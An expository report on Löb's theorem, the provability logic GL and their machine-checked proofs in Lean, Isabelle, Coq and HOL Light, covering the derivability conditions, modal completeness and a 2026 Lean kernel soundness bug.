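# Machine-checked Löb's theorem and provability logic, and the agent-foundations results that rest on them

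## What is Löb's theorem, and what does it mean for a machine to check it?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers, and to other theories that contain enough arithmetic. For any sentence P in its language, such a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can already prove P. Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. In the 1970s, logicians developed a modal logic around the theorem and named it GL, after Gödel and Löb. A modal logic has an extra operator on sentences, which in GL is read as "it is provable that".

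The theorem has uses outside pure logic. Some logics for reasoning about programs include a rule of the same form. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment theory that studies idealized decision-makers mathematically, use the theorem to show how programs that search for proofs about one another can cooperate. It also explains why such a program has trouble proving that a successor as strong as itself is reliable. Logicians and computer scientists have been re-proving the theorem and related results in proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof.

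### Sentences, codes and provability

Peano arithmetic (PA) has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication, order and equality. Some of its axioms state basic facts, such as x + 0 = x and the associative laws. The rest are instances of induction: for each formula φ, if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) define PA this way in the proof assistant Lean, along with a weaker theory, IΣ1, which keeps the basic facts but allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. A Σ1 formula asserts that some number has a property that a finite calculation can check. IΣ1 is still strong enough for Löb's theorem.

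Logicians write PA ⊢ A to mean that some proof from the axioms of PA ends in A.

The language of PA has names for numbers but not for sentences or proofs, so Gödel assigned numbers to both. The number assigned to a sentence A is its code, or Gödel number, written ⌜A⌝. A proof is a finite list of formulas and also gets a code. A calculation can check whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x, and a formula of arithmetic, Proof(p, x), can express this relation. The provability predicate is then "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", which is a Σ1 formula. □A abbreviates the sentence we get by replacing x with ⌜A⌝ in this predicate. Saitou and Noguchi point out that no choice of coding is canonical. Under theirs, a proof of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ.

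The symbols ⊢ and □ are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ A" is a statement about PA made from outside it, while □A is a sentence in PA's own language, a long claim about numbers that PA may prove, refute or leave undecided.

Löb's 1955 paper also picked out three properties of the provability predicate, which replaced a more complicated set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939. They are now known as the derivability conditions:

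- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because any proof of A has a specific code p, and PA can verify by calculation that p codes a proof of A. D2 holds because anyone with proofs of A → B and A can join them and add one step of modus ponens, the rule that derives B from those two sentences. D3 formalizes the reasoning behind D1 within PA, and it takes far more work to prove than the other two. Like many others, Saitou and Noguchi derive it from the more general principle that the theory proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. D3 is the case where S is □A, which is itself a Σ1 sentence.

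D1 applies only to theorems. It does not justify the implication A → □A, so someone who assumes A for the sake of argument cannot then infer □A. The converse rule also holds: if PA ⊢ □A, then PA ⊢ A. It is correct because PA proves no false Σ1 sentences, but the proof of Löb's theorem does not use it. Löb's theorem is about when PA proves the implication □A → A, which is a much stronger requirement than the converse rule.

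One more tool is necessary, the diagonal lemma. For every formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence B such that

PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝).

Let D(x) be the formula "C holds of the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number x into the formula with code x", and let B be the sentence D(⌜D⌝). Then B states that C holds of the code of the sentence obtained by substituting ⌜D⌝ into D. That sentence is B itself, so B is equivalent to C(⌜B⌝), and PA can prove the equivalence.

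If C(x) is "x is not provable", the lemma yields Gödel's 1931 sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, so PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a sentence B is provable, or even true, when PA proves B ↔ □B. Gödel's argument does not settle either question.

### The theorem and its proof

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □σ → σ, then PA ⊢ σ.

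This settles Henkin's question at once. If PA proves B ↔ □B, then in particular it proves □B → B, so it proves B.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it proves S itself. This tends to surprise people, because everything PA proves is true, and they might expect PA to prove each instance of that fact. PA proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2" because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. It does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless it is inconsistent. For an unsettled conjecture, a PA proof of "if this is provable, then it is true" would guarantee that PA also proves the conjecture.

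The proof starts from a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then σ". Every entry in the middle column below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → σ) | Diagonal lemma, with C(x) as "if x is provable, then σ" |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → σ) | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → σ)) | **D1** on line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → σ) | **D2** on line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → σ) → (□□ψ → □σ) | **D2** |
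| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □σ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | **D3** |
| 8 | □ψ → □σ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □σ → σ | The hypothesis of the theorem |
| 10 | □ψ → σ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | Line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | **D1** on line 11 |
| 13 | σ | Lines 10 and 12 |

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, so lines 1 to 8 hold for any σ. The only facts about codes or proofs it uses are D1 and D2, twice each, and D3 and the diagonal lemma, once each. The same thirteen lines therefore work for any theory and predicate that satisfy these conditions, and this abstract version of the theorem is easy to formalise in a proof assistant. Nearly all the work is in showing that the provability predicate of an actual theory satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

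Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where σ is ⊥, a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency. Since ¬X is equivalent to X → ⊥, this sentence is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then it also proves ⊥, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

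Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA ⊢ □σ → σ, and add ¬σ to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory, PA + ¬σ, proves ¬□σ, which means that PA does not prove σ. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬σ, because PA + ¬σ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves σ. So PA + ¬σ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and hence PA proves σ. Some people find this proof easier to remember than the table, but it assumes a theorem whose usual proof needs the same derivability conditions.

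Löb also showed that PA can prove a version of the theorem about itself:

PA ⊢ □(□σ → σ) → □σ.

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, while the formalized Löb's theorem is a sentence of arithmetic for each σ, □(□σ → σ) → □σ, that PA itself proves. The first eight lines of the table also make up most of this proof. By line 8, PA proves □ψ → □σ. So PA also proves (□σ → σ) → (□ψ → σ), which by line 1 is equivalent to (□σ → σ) → ψ. Applying D1 and then D2 gives □(□σ → σ) → □ψ, and combining this with line 8 gives □(□σ → σ) → □σ.

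### The logic GL

In the formalized theorem, σ can be any sentence, so it is natural to treat the theorem as a law about the box and ignore the arithmetic. The law first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic. Systematic work began in the early 1970s.

The formulas of GL consist of propositional variables p, q and so on, the constant ⊥, the arrow →, and □. The other connectives are abbreviations. GL has every tautology of propositional logic as an axiom and modus ponens as a rule. What it adds about the box corresponds closely to the facts about PA:

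| In GL | Form | Fact about PA |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation (a rule) | from A, infer □A | D1 |
| Axiom K | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| Axiom 4 | □A → □□A | D3 |
| Löb's axiom | □(□A → A) → □A | Formalized Löb's theorem |

Axiom 4 is redundant, although Saitou and Noguchi include it in their Lean definition because they found its derivation "a tedious puzzle". The derivation applies Löb's axiom to the formula B = A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, the formula A → (□B → B) is a theorem. Necessitation and K turn it into □A → □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom then gives □A → □B. Since □B implies □□A, we get □A → □□A, which is axiom 4.

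If we replace each variable in a theorem of GL with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as the provability predicate of PA, the result is always a theorem of PA, because every axiom and rule in the table has a counterpart in PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that a modal formula is a theorem of GL if PA proves it under every such reading.

GL's axioms do not include the schema □A → A, and adding it would make GL inconsistent. If □⊥ → ⊥ were an axiom, necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would then give ⊥. In logics of knowledge, where the schema means "if someone knows A, then A", it is usually a basic law.

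We need models to show that GL does *not* prove a formula. A finite GL-model is a finite, non-empty set of points with a relation between them, pictured as arrows, and a choice of which variables are true at each point. The relation must be transitive (if an arrow leads from x to y and another from y to z, one leads from x to z) and irreflexive (no arrow leads from a point to itself). The connectives behave as usual at each point, and □A is true at x when A is true at every point that an arrow from x leads to.

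The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, with one arrow from a to b.

No arrow leaves b, so □A is true at b for every A, including ⊥. Löb's axiom has □A as its conclusion, so it is true at b. At a, the formula □A is true exactly when A is true at b. The formula □(□A → A) is true at a exactly when □A → A is true at b, and since □A is true at b, this holds exactly when A is true at b. The two sides of Löb's axiom therefore have the same truth value at a, so the axiom is true there too, for every formula A and every assignment of truth values to the variables.

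If p is false at b, then □p → p fails there, because □p is true at b. If p is instead true at b and false at a, then □p → p fails at a.

The same model illustrates Gödel's second theorem. The consistency sentence ¬□⊥ is true at a because ⊥ is false at b, but □¬□⊥ is false at a because □⊥ is true at b. So consistency can hold at a point without being provable there. This also confirms the earlier warning about D1, since A → □A fails at a when A is ¬□⊥.

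Löb's axiom holds in every finite GL-model for a similar reason. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at x and □A is not. Then some arrow from x leads to a point where A is false. From there, we keep following arrows to points where A is false until no such arrow remains. This happens at some point y, because the model is finite and a transitive, irreflexive relation has no cycles. A is true at every point y has an arrow to, so □A is true at y. By transitivity, x has an arrow to y, so □A → A is also true at y. Then A must be true at y, which is a contradiction. Without irreflexivity, the axiom can fail. On a single point with an arrow to itself and p false, □p is false, so □p → p is true, and therefore □(□p → p) is true.

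Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that hold at every point of every finite GL-model. So any formula GL doesn't prove fails at some point of a finite model, which can be drawn as a diagram like the one above. GL is therefore decidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although provability in PA is not.

### What a kernel check guarantees

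A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. Most of the program is the editor, the libraries and the tactics (procedures that search for proof steps), which are large and change often. The guarantee that a proof is valid depends on a much smaller part called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Even if a tactic has bugs, the kernel still checks whatever it produces.

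Logicians have long used "formalize" to mean stating and proving something inside a formal theory such as PA, while computer scientists use it to mean proving something in a proof assistant. This report follows Saitou and Noguchi in using "formalize" for the first sense and "mechanize" for the second. The formalized Löb's theorem is a theorem of arithmetic that can be proved with pencil and paper, as above. Mechanizing it means having a kernel check that arithmetic proves it. This involves three layers: the sentence σ, the theory with its box, and Lean, in which both are defined.

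According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel's acceptance of a statement means that the statement has a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in everything the file imports. An accepted statement can still be false, because users can declare any axioms they like and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. The manual's chapter *Axioms* gives a two-line example that postulates falsehood and derives 2 = 5. The kernel accepts it because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom.

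The marker "sorry" works in the same way. It stands in for a missing proof so the author can continue and return to it later, and it uses an axiom from which anything follows. Lean flags a theorem whose own proof contains a sorry, but a theorem that relies on one elsewhere still gets the usual check marks in the editor. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a result depends on, directly or indirectly. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms. If the list contains no others, the result doesn't depend on a sorry or any other added axiom.

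An author who has not proved D3 for PA can therefore either declare it as an axiom or prove a conditional theorem. If D3 is declared as an axiom, every result that depends on it is only as reliable as that axiom. Saitou and Noguchi report that Russell O'Connor's earlier mechanization took several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem as axioms. The conditional theorem states that Löb's theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Its proof needs no extra axiom, but it applies to PA only once somebody proves that PA's provability predicate satisfies the three conditions.

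Kernels can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a sorry-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof, which he made with the help of AI, exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled one kind of definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of falsehood on 28 July, and a fix followed an hour after the report. The exploit worked even against comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool, according to the release note from Lean (2026). Comparator matches a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement and can run several independently written kernels on it. One of those kernels, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and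 a separate one in nanoda. In September, version 4.34.0 of Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness problems found by adversarial testing with AI.

These episodes matter most for proofs from a source that might be trying to cheat, and the manual lists unreviewed AI output as one such source. The July exploit needed a program written to mislead the kernel, which someone honestly trying to prove Löb's theorem is unlikely to write by accident.

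Faulty assumptions and badly chosen theorem statements are a more common danger than bugs in the prover. In a mailing-list exchange among Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues, Lawrence Paulson, the original author of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or "proofs of irrelevant properties". A kernel establishes that a statement has a proof, but people have to read the statement and every definition it depends on to judge whether it means what they take it to mean.

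The ordinary provability predicate is true of a sentence A when some number codes a proof of A. Rosser's provability predicate also requires that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If PA is consistent, the two predicates are true of exactly the same sentences. But whenever PA refutes a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is not Rosser-provable, and it does not always do this for ordinary provability. PA refutes ⊥, so it proves that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable, and in that sense proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem fails for Rosser's predicate, so D2 or D3 must fail for it as well. In Saitou and Noguchi's Lean code, one theorem states that a consistent theory does not prove `B.con`, and another states that it does. The kernel accepts both, and the only thing that distinguishes them is a short assumption about which kind of predicate `B` is.

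## Has Löb's theorem been machine-checked for actual theories of arithmetic?

Yes, a Lean library by Saitou and Noguchi contains both Löb's theorem and its formalized version for PA, IΣ1 and a wide class of theories that extend IΣ1. The nearest earlier result is a 2024 proof in Isabelle by Janis Bailitis, for a theory of finite sets that is as strong as PA. The other mechanizations discussed here either do not prove Löb's theorem or prove it only by assuming that some predicate satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

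### Abstract and concrete proofs

An abstract mechanization of Löb's theorem assumes D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma, so it leaves open whether any interesting predicate satisfies them. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, points out that a useless predicate satisfies them. If □A is the sentence 0 = 0 for every A, then D1, D2 and D3 hold, and Löb's theorem reduces to the fact that a theory which proves "if 0 = 0, then σ" also proves σ.

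A concrete mechanization defines the provability predicate of a particular theory and proves the conditions for it. A predicate can be true of exactly the provable sentences and still fail these conditions, as Rosser's predicate does. Bailitis gives another example, which goes back to Mostowski, where □ᴹA means "A has a proof, and A is not ⊥". In a consistent theory ⊥ has no proof, so □ᴹ is true of exactly the same sentences as □. But the theory proves ¬□ᴹ⊥ directly from the definition, so Löb's theorem fails for □ᴹ. The predicate violates D2, because □ᴹ(A → ⊥) and □ᴹA do not yield □ᴹ⊥.

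For much of the project, Bailitis believed in a shortcut that this example rules out. Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, is compatible with an axiom known as Church's thesis, which guarantees a formula of arithmetic for every function one can define in Coq. The axiom would supply a proof-checking formula without anyone having to write it out. But it only determines how the formula behaves on particular numbers. For the function that adds 1, it would give a formula φ for which the theory proves φ(0, 1), φ(1, 2) and so on, but perhaps not "for every x, φ(x, x + 1)". D2 and D3 are implications about proofs in general, so proving them requires general statements like the last one.

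### Why D3 is the expensive condition

D1 concerns one theorem at a time. If A has a proof, then □A is a true Σ1 sentence, and the theories in question prove every true Σ1 sentence. An author can prove this last fact once, in the proof assistant's own logic and with its automation, without writing out a derivation in arithmetic.

D3 looks similar but does not follow from D1. Its proof must work inside the theory, assuming only that some number codes a proof of A, with no specific number given. The usual proof shows S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S, by induction on the structure of S. The induction becomes difficult when S has the form "there is a y such that B(y)", because it then has to handle B(y), which has a free variable.

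The correct statement is that if B holds of y, then there is a proof of the sentence we get by writing the name of y's value into B. The simpler statement B(y) → □B(y) is wrong because the code of B(y) is a fixed number in which y appears only as a coded letter, so □B(y) does not depend on the value of y. For example, suppose B(y) is "y = 0". When y is 0 the hypothesis is true, but the formula "y = 0" is not a theorem, since it does not hold for every y. To express the correct statement, the theory needs a way to get from a value to the code of a name for it and to substitute that code into the code of B. It also has to prove that both operations behave properly for every value.

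Gödel's *first* incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentence, can be derived without all this, from D1 and its converse. It was therefore machine-checked decades before the second theorem.

### From Shankar to Popescu and Traytel

Shankar mechanized the first incompleteness theorem in 1986 in the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, for a theory of finite sets. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, proved it for arithmetic, including PA. Without sets, he had to code lists of numbers using only addition and multiplication, which required a device of Gödel's and a proof of the Chinese remainder theorem. The development was almost 45,000 lines long. O'Connor did not prove the second theorem, but he listed the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3 as the steps towards it and named D3 as the hardest.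 According to Bailitis, Harrison proved the first theorem in HOL Light, but proved the second only by assuming the three conditions.

*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson 2021) describes the first complete mechanization of the second theorem, which dates from 2015. Paulson replaced arithmetic with the theory of hereditarily finite (HF) sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite. The theory has a constant for the empty set, an operation that adds one member to a set, and an induction principle for sets built this way. Pairs, lists and formulas are much easier to represent as sets than as numbers, so he did not need O'Connor's number theory.

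Proving D3 was still laborious. A set can have several names, since one can build {0, 1} by adding 0 first or 1 first. Paulson therefore gave up on a function from sets to names and used a relation between a set and the codes of all its names. The simplest case of the induction, where the formula is "x ∈ y", took nearly 340 lines because he had to prove it together with a matching claim about subsets. Showing that coded substitution behaves as expected on a compound term took nearly 150 lines. The supporting lemmas about coded syntax ran to more than 2,800 lines, most of them small steps written out in the HF calculus. The second theorem accounts for about 4,600 of the 12,400 lines.

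Paulson began the project after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the second incompleteness theorem rigorously, and by the end he had some sympathy for that view. He found that even careful textbooks are unclear about the step from a value to its name, and that one well-known account is mistaken about which variables remain free. A companion paper for logicians, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), discusses a crucial step in the proof of the second theorem that other presentations describe poorly.

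HF and PA can each interpret the other, so a logician who has seen the theorem for one will expect it for the other. To transfer the mechanized result, however, someone would have to mechanize the translation between the theories and prove within arithmetic that the translation preserves provability.

Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, investigated how little the theorems need to assume. Their Isabelle development leaves terms and formulas unspecified and treats substitution as an operation that obeys some axioms. They ask whether these hypotheses are reasonable and consistent, and as a partial answer they applied part of the framework to Paulson's HF sets. This improved his second incompleteness theorem, which now requires only that the theory be consistent, rather than that its axioms be true. Their Isabelle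 library entry, *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Popescu and Traytel, 2026), also has a chapter that proves Löb's theorem at the same abstract level.

They include a variant of the second theorem due to Jeroslow, which does not need D2 and expresses consistency as "no sentence is both provable and refutable". Jeroslow noted that his approach is too weak to give Löb's theorem, so a mechanized proof of the second incompleteness theorem does not always yield Löb's theorem. The choice of conditions matters more generally, since *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) shows that, between the older Hilbert–Bernays conditions and Löb's, neither set of conditions implies the other.

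### Bailitis's two developments

Paulson had everything he needed for Löb's theorem but did not prove it. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, added a proof in slightly more than 100 lines of Isabelle. The theorem covers every sentence of HF set theory, with Paulson's provability predicate as the box, and the proof closely follows the usual thirteen-line one.

The proof of D3 takes one line because D3 is a special case of Paulson's result for Σ sentences. D2 took a little more work, because Paulson had stated it as a rule (from proofs of □(A → B) and □A, get a proof of □B), whereas Löb's argument uses it as an implication inside the theory. Bailitis derived the implication by applying Paulson's machinery to the tautology A → ((A → B) → B). The file does not include the formalized Löb's theorem, although the proof of that theorem uses the same ingredients.

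The larger part of the thesis, about 2,450 lines of Coq, contains an abstract proof of both versions of Löb's theorem from D1, D2 and D3, and an attempt at a concrete predicate for arithmetic. To avoid coding lists as numbers, Bailitis added lists to the language of PA, with symbols for joining two lists, measuring a list's length and looking up an entry, and axioms for each. A proof is then a list of formulas in which every entry is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries by modus ponens.

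Once lists are available, proving D2 requires joining two lists and adding one entry, but checking this inside the theory took dozens of small lemmas about sums and list positions. D1 followed from D2. Bailitis did not prove D3, called "internal necessitation" in the thesis, and predicted that the argument would be harder in arithmetic than it had been for sets. Saitou and Noguchi correctly credit Bailitis with Löb's theorem in both Isabelle and Rocq, though the Rocq version is conditional.

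(A 2016 Agda proof of Löb's theorem by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein concerns type theories, not arithmetic.)

### The Lean proof for arithmetic

Bailitis submitted the thesis on 20 August 2024. On 4 September 2024, the Lean project completed its proof of the second incompleteness theorem for arithmetic, including D3, with no steps left as `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof). Saitou and Noguchi published their account two years later and know of no earlier full mechanization that stays within arithmetic.

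Their code has an abstract layer and a concrete one. The abstract layer centres on a structure called `Provability`, which involves two theories. The box is about proofs in T, and T₀ is a base theory, possibly weaker, that proves facts about the box. A `Provability` object consists of a formula with one free variable and a proof of D1, the condition that whenever T ⊢ σ, T₀ ⊢ □σ. D2 and D3 are separate properties that a user can prove for a given predicate, so the structure also covers Rosser's predicate, which cannot have both. Another property is that T₀ has the diagonal lemma. From D1, D2, D3, the diagonal lemma and the assumption that T extends T₀, they derive both versions of Löb's theorem.

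The concrete layer supplies an actual predicate, and here Saitou and Noguchi avoided most of the work that Paulson describes. Proving D3 directly would mean working with "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system": proofs coded in IΣ1, inside IΣ1, inside Lean. They instead used Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, by which a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. To show IΣ1 ⊢ φ, it is therefore enough to show that φ is true in an arbitrary model V of IΣ1. This can be done by ordinary mathematical reasoning, with help from Lean's tactics, without anyone having to write a derivation in IΣ1.

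The drawback is that V may contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and induction in V is available only for Σ1 formulas. Every definition and every induction therefore has a side condition on the formula's complexity. An automated search procedure proves most of these conditions.

To talk about formulas and proofs in V, they first represent finite sets as numbers. The number x is a member of y when the binary digit of y for 2ˣ is 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, or 8 + 4 + 1, so it represents the set {0, 2, 3}. This definition uses powers of 2, which the language of arithmetic has no symbol for, so they also had to mechanize a known but intricate definition of exponentiation from addition and multiplication.

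Terms, formulas and proofs are all things one builds in stages from smaller things of the same kind. Paulson verified each such construction separately and admits to a good deal of cut and paste. Saitou and Noguchi prove one general theorem, a version of the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem for models of IΣ1. It concerns an operation Φ that takes a collection C of objects already built and returns those that one more step can build from them. For formulas, Φ(C) would contain the atomic formulas, along with "A and B" whenever A and B are in C, and so on for the other connectives and the quantifiers. The theorem has three hypotheses:

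- **Definability.** When a number c codes the set C, "x is in Φ(C)" is a Δ1 property of x and c, which means that both it and its negation have Σ1 definitions.
- **Monotonicity.** If C is contained in C′, then Φ(C) is contained in Φ(C′).
- **Finiteness.** If x is in Φ(C), then for some m it is already in Φ of those members of C that are less than m.

It follows that some Σ1 collection F satisfies Φ(F) = F. If the bound m can always be x itself, F is Δ1. In that case, one can also prove Σ1 and Π1 facts about its members by induction on how they are built (a Π1 formula is the negation of a Σ1 formula). Formulas and proofs meet this stronger requirement because the code of a part is smaller than the code of the whole.

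A statement such as ¬□⊥ has to be a single formula, the same in every model, but the arguments above take place in one model at a time. The Lean code therefore splits each construction into a `Blueprint`, which is the defining formula, and a `Construction`, which proves that the formula behaves as intended in a given model.

To prove D3, Saitou and Noguchi first show that if a Σ1 sentence S is true in a model V of IΣ1, then "T proves S" is also true in V. Since this holds for every such V, the completeness theorem gives IΣ1 ⊢ S → □S, and D3 follows. This step requires T to contain the basic axioms of arithmetic, but not induction.

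The final theorem applies to any sentence σ and any theory T in the language of arithmetic that extends IΣ1 and has a Δ1-definable set of axioms. Writing □ for provability in T, it has two parts:

- **Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □σ → σ, then T ⊢ σ.
- **Formalized Löb's theorem.** IΣ1 ⊢ □(□σ → σ) → □σ.

Neither part assumes that T is consistent or that its axioms are true. In the second part, IΣ1 proves the formalized theorem even when T is a much stronger theory, such as PA. Saitou and Noguchi also check that the axioms of PA and of IΣ1 are Δ1-definable, so the result applies to both theories. They show that their predicate is true of exactly the sentences T proves, which rules out trivial predicates like the one that is always 0 = 0.

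The hypotheses exclude some theories. A set theory such as ZF is not in the language of arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to it as it stands. If a program can list a theory's axioms but the axioms have no Δ1 definition, the theorem covers that theory only indirectly. A standard trick replaces the axioms with an equivalent Δ1-definable set, but the box then refers to proofs from the new axioms. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet proved inside arithmetic that the two notions of provability agree.

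Löb's theorem can be proved with the same ingredients as their proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Noguchi, posting as SnO2WMaN (2026), submitted it in January 2026 to the list of well-known theorems kept by Lean's mathematics library, in *1000 Theorems about Mathematical Logic*. The project's package page, Lean Reservoir's *Foundation*, lists it among the main results.

| Work and system | Theory | Built | Assumed or missing | Formalized Löb's theorem |
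|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, Coq | Weak arithmetic and PA | Coding of proofs; first incompleteness theorem | Derivability conditions for the second theorem | No |
| Paulson, Isabelle | HF sets | Predicate, D1–D3, both incompleteness theorems | Truth of any axiom added to HF; no Löb's theorem | No |
| Popescu and Traytel, Isabelle | Unspecified | Abstract Löb's theorem | D1–D3 and enough coding for the diagonal lemma | Not listed |
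| Bailitis, Isabelle | HF sets | Löb's theorem for Paulson's predicate | As for Paulson | No |
| Bailitis, Coq, abstract part | Any with the diagonal lemma | Abstract Löb's theorem | D1–D3 | Yes, conditionally |
| Bailitis, Coq, concrete part | PA with added list functions | Predicate, D1, D2 | D3 | No |
| Saitou and Noguchi, Lean | PA, IΣ1 and other Δ1-definable extensions of IΣ1 | Predicate, D1–D3, diagonal lemma, Löb's theorem | Nothing further | Yes |

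## Can a verified program decide what the provability logic GL proves?

Yes, in the sense that a user can give the proof assistant HOL Light a modal formula and get back either a theorem that GL proves it or a finite GL-model in which it fails. HOL Light's kernel now checks both kinds of answer. The developers rely on a pen-and-paper proof that the search always ends.

All of this depends on modal completeness, Segerberg's theorem that GL proves A exactly when A is true at every point of every finite GL-model. The hard part of the proof is finding a finite countermodel for each formula GL does not prove.

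Completeness makes GL decidable in principle. To decide whether GL proves a formula A, a program can run two searches in parallel, one through all GL proofs and one through all finite GL-models that interpret only the variables in A. If GL proves A, the first search finds a proof. Otherwise, the second finds a model where A fails. This method is impractical, but it shows why the models have to be finite.

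### Why the usual proof does not work

Logicians prove completeness for most well-known modal logics with a single large model, called the canonical model. Its points are the maximal consistent sets of formulas. A set is consistent if the logic does not refute any finite part of it, and maximal if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. Logicians define the arrows between points so that a formula is true at a point exactly when it belongs to that point. Every formula the logic does not prove is missing from some maximal consistent set, so it is false at that point.

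GL blocks this construction because it is not compact: an infinite set of formulas can be impossible to satisfy even though every finite part of it can be satisfied. Write ◇A for ¬□¬A, which is true at a point when some arrow leads from there to a point where A is true. Now take the infinite list

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

Any finite part of the list is true at the start of a long enough chain of points, with p₀ true only at the next point, p₁ only at the one after that, and so on. But if the whole list is true at x, then x has an arrow to a point where p₀ is true, which has an arrow to a point where p₁ is true, and so on without end. A finite GL-model has no cycles, so it cannot contain such an endless path.

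Infinite models don't help, because Löb's axiom holds for every choice of which variables are true only when the arrows are transitive and no path of arrows goes on forever. HOL Light has also checked this fact.

Consistency depends only on finite parts, so the list is consistent in GL, and some maximal consistent set contains all of it. That set would have to be a point of the canonical model, but no point of any model of GL makes all the set's members true.

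### The proof in HOL Light

In *A Formal Proof of Modal Completeness for Provability Logic*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2021) mechanized the theorem by adapting a proof from George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability*. They knew of no earlier mechanization. Boolos builds a separate model for each unprovable formula A, using only the subformulas of A (the formulas A is built from, including A itself) and their negations. There are finitely many of these, so infinite lists like the one above never arise.

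*Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) gives a fuller account, in which the points are finite lists of formulas. A list is consistent if GL does not prove the negation of its conjunction. It is maximal for A if it has no repetitions and contains, for each subformula B of A, either B or ¬B. The proof extends a consistent list to a maximal one by going through the missing subformulas in turn, adding B if the result is consistent and ¬B otherwise. Boolos's book only sketches this step, using a more intricate manipulation of formulas.

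An arrow leads from list w to list x when two conditions hold:

- for every □B in w, both □B and B are in x;
- some □E is in x while ¬□E is in w.

The second condition rules out an arrow from w to itself, because a consistent list cannot contain both □E and ¬□E. Together the conditions also make the relation transitive.

It remains to show that membership and truth agree, and the box is the only difficult case. Suppose ¬□B is in w. We need an arrow from w to some x that contains ¬B. We collect C and □C for every □C in w, and add □B and ¬B. If this collection is consistent, we can extend it to a maximal list x. Then there is an arrow from w to x, with B as the E in the second condition.

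If the collection were inconsistent, GL would prove that those formulas C and □C together imply □B → B. By necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4, the formulas □C alone would then imply □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, they would also imply □B, so w would be inconsistent, contrary to assumption.

Suppose GL does not prove a formula A. Then the list containing only ¬A is consistent, so it extends to a maximal list, and A is false at that point.

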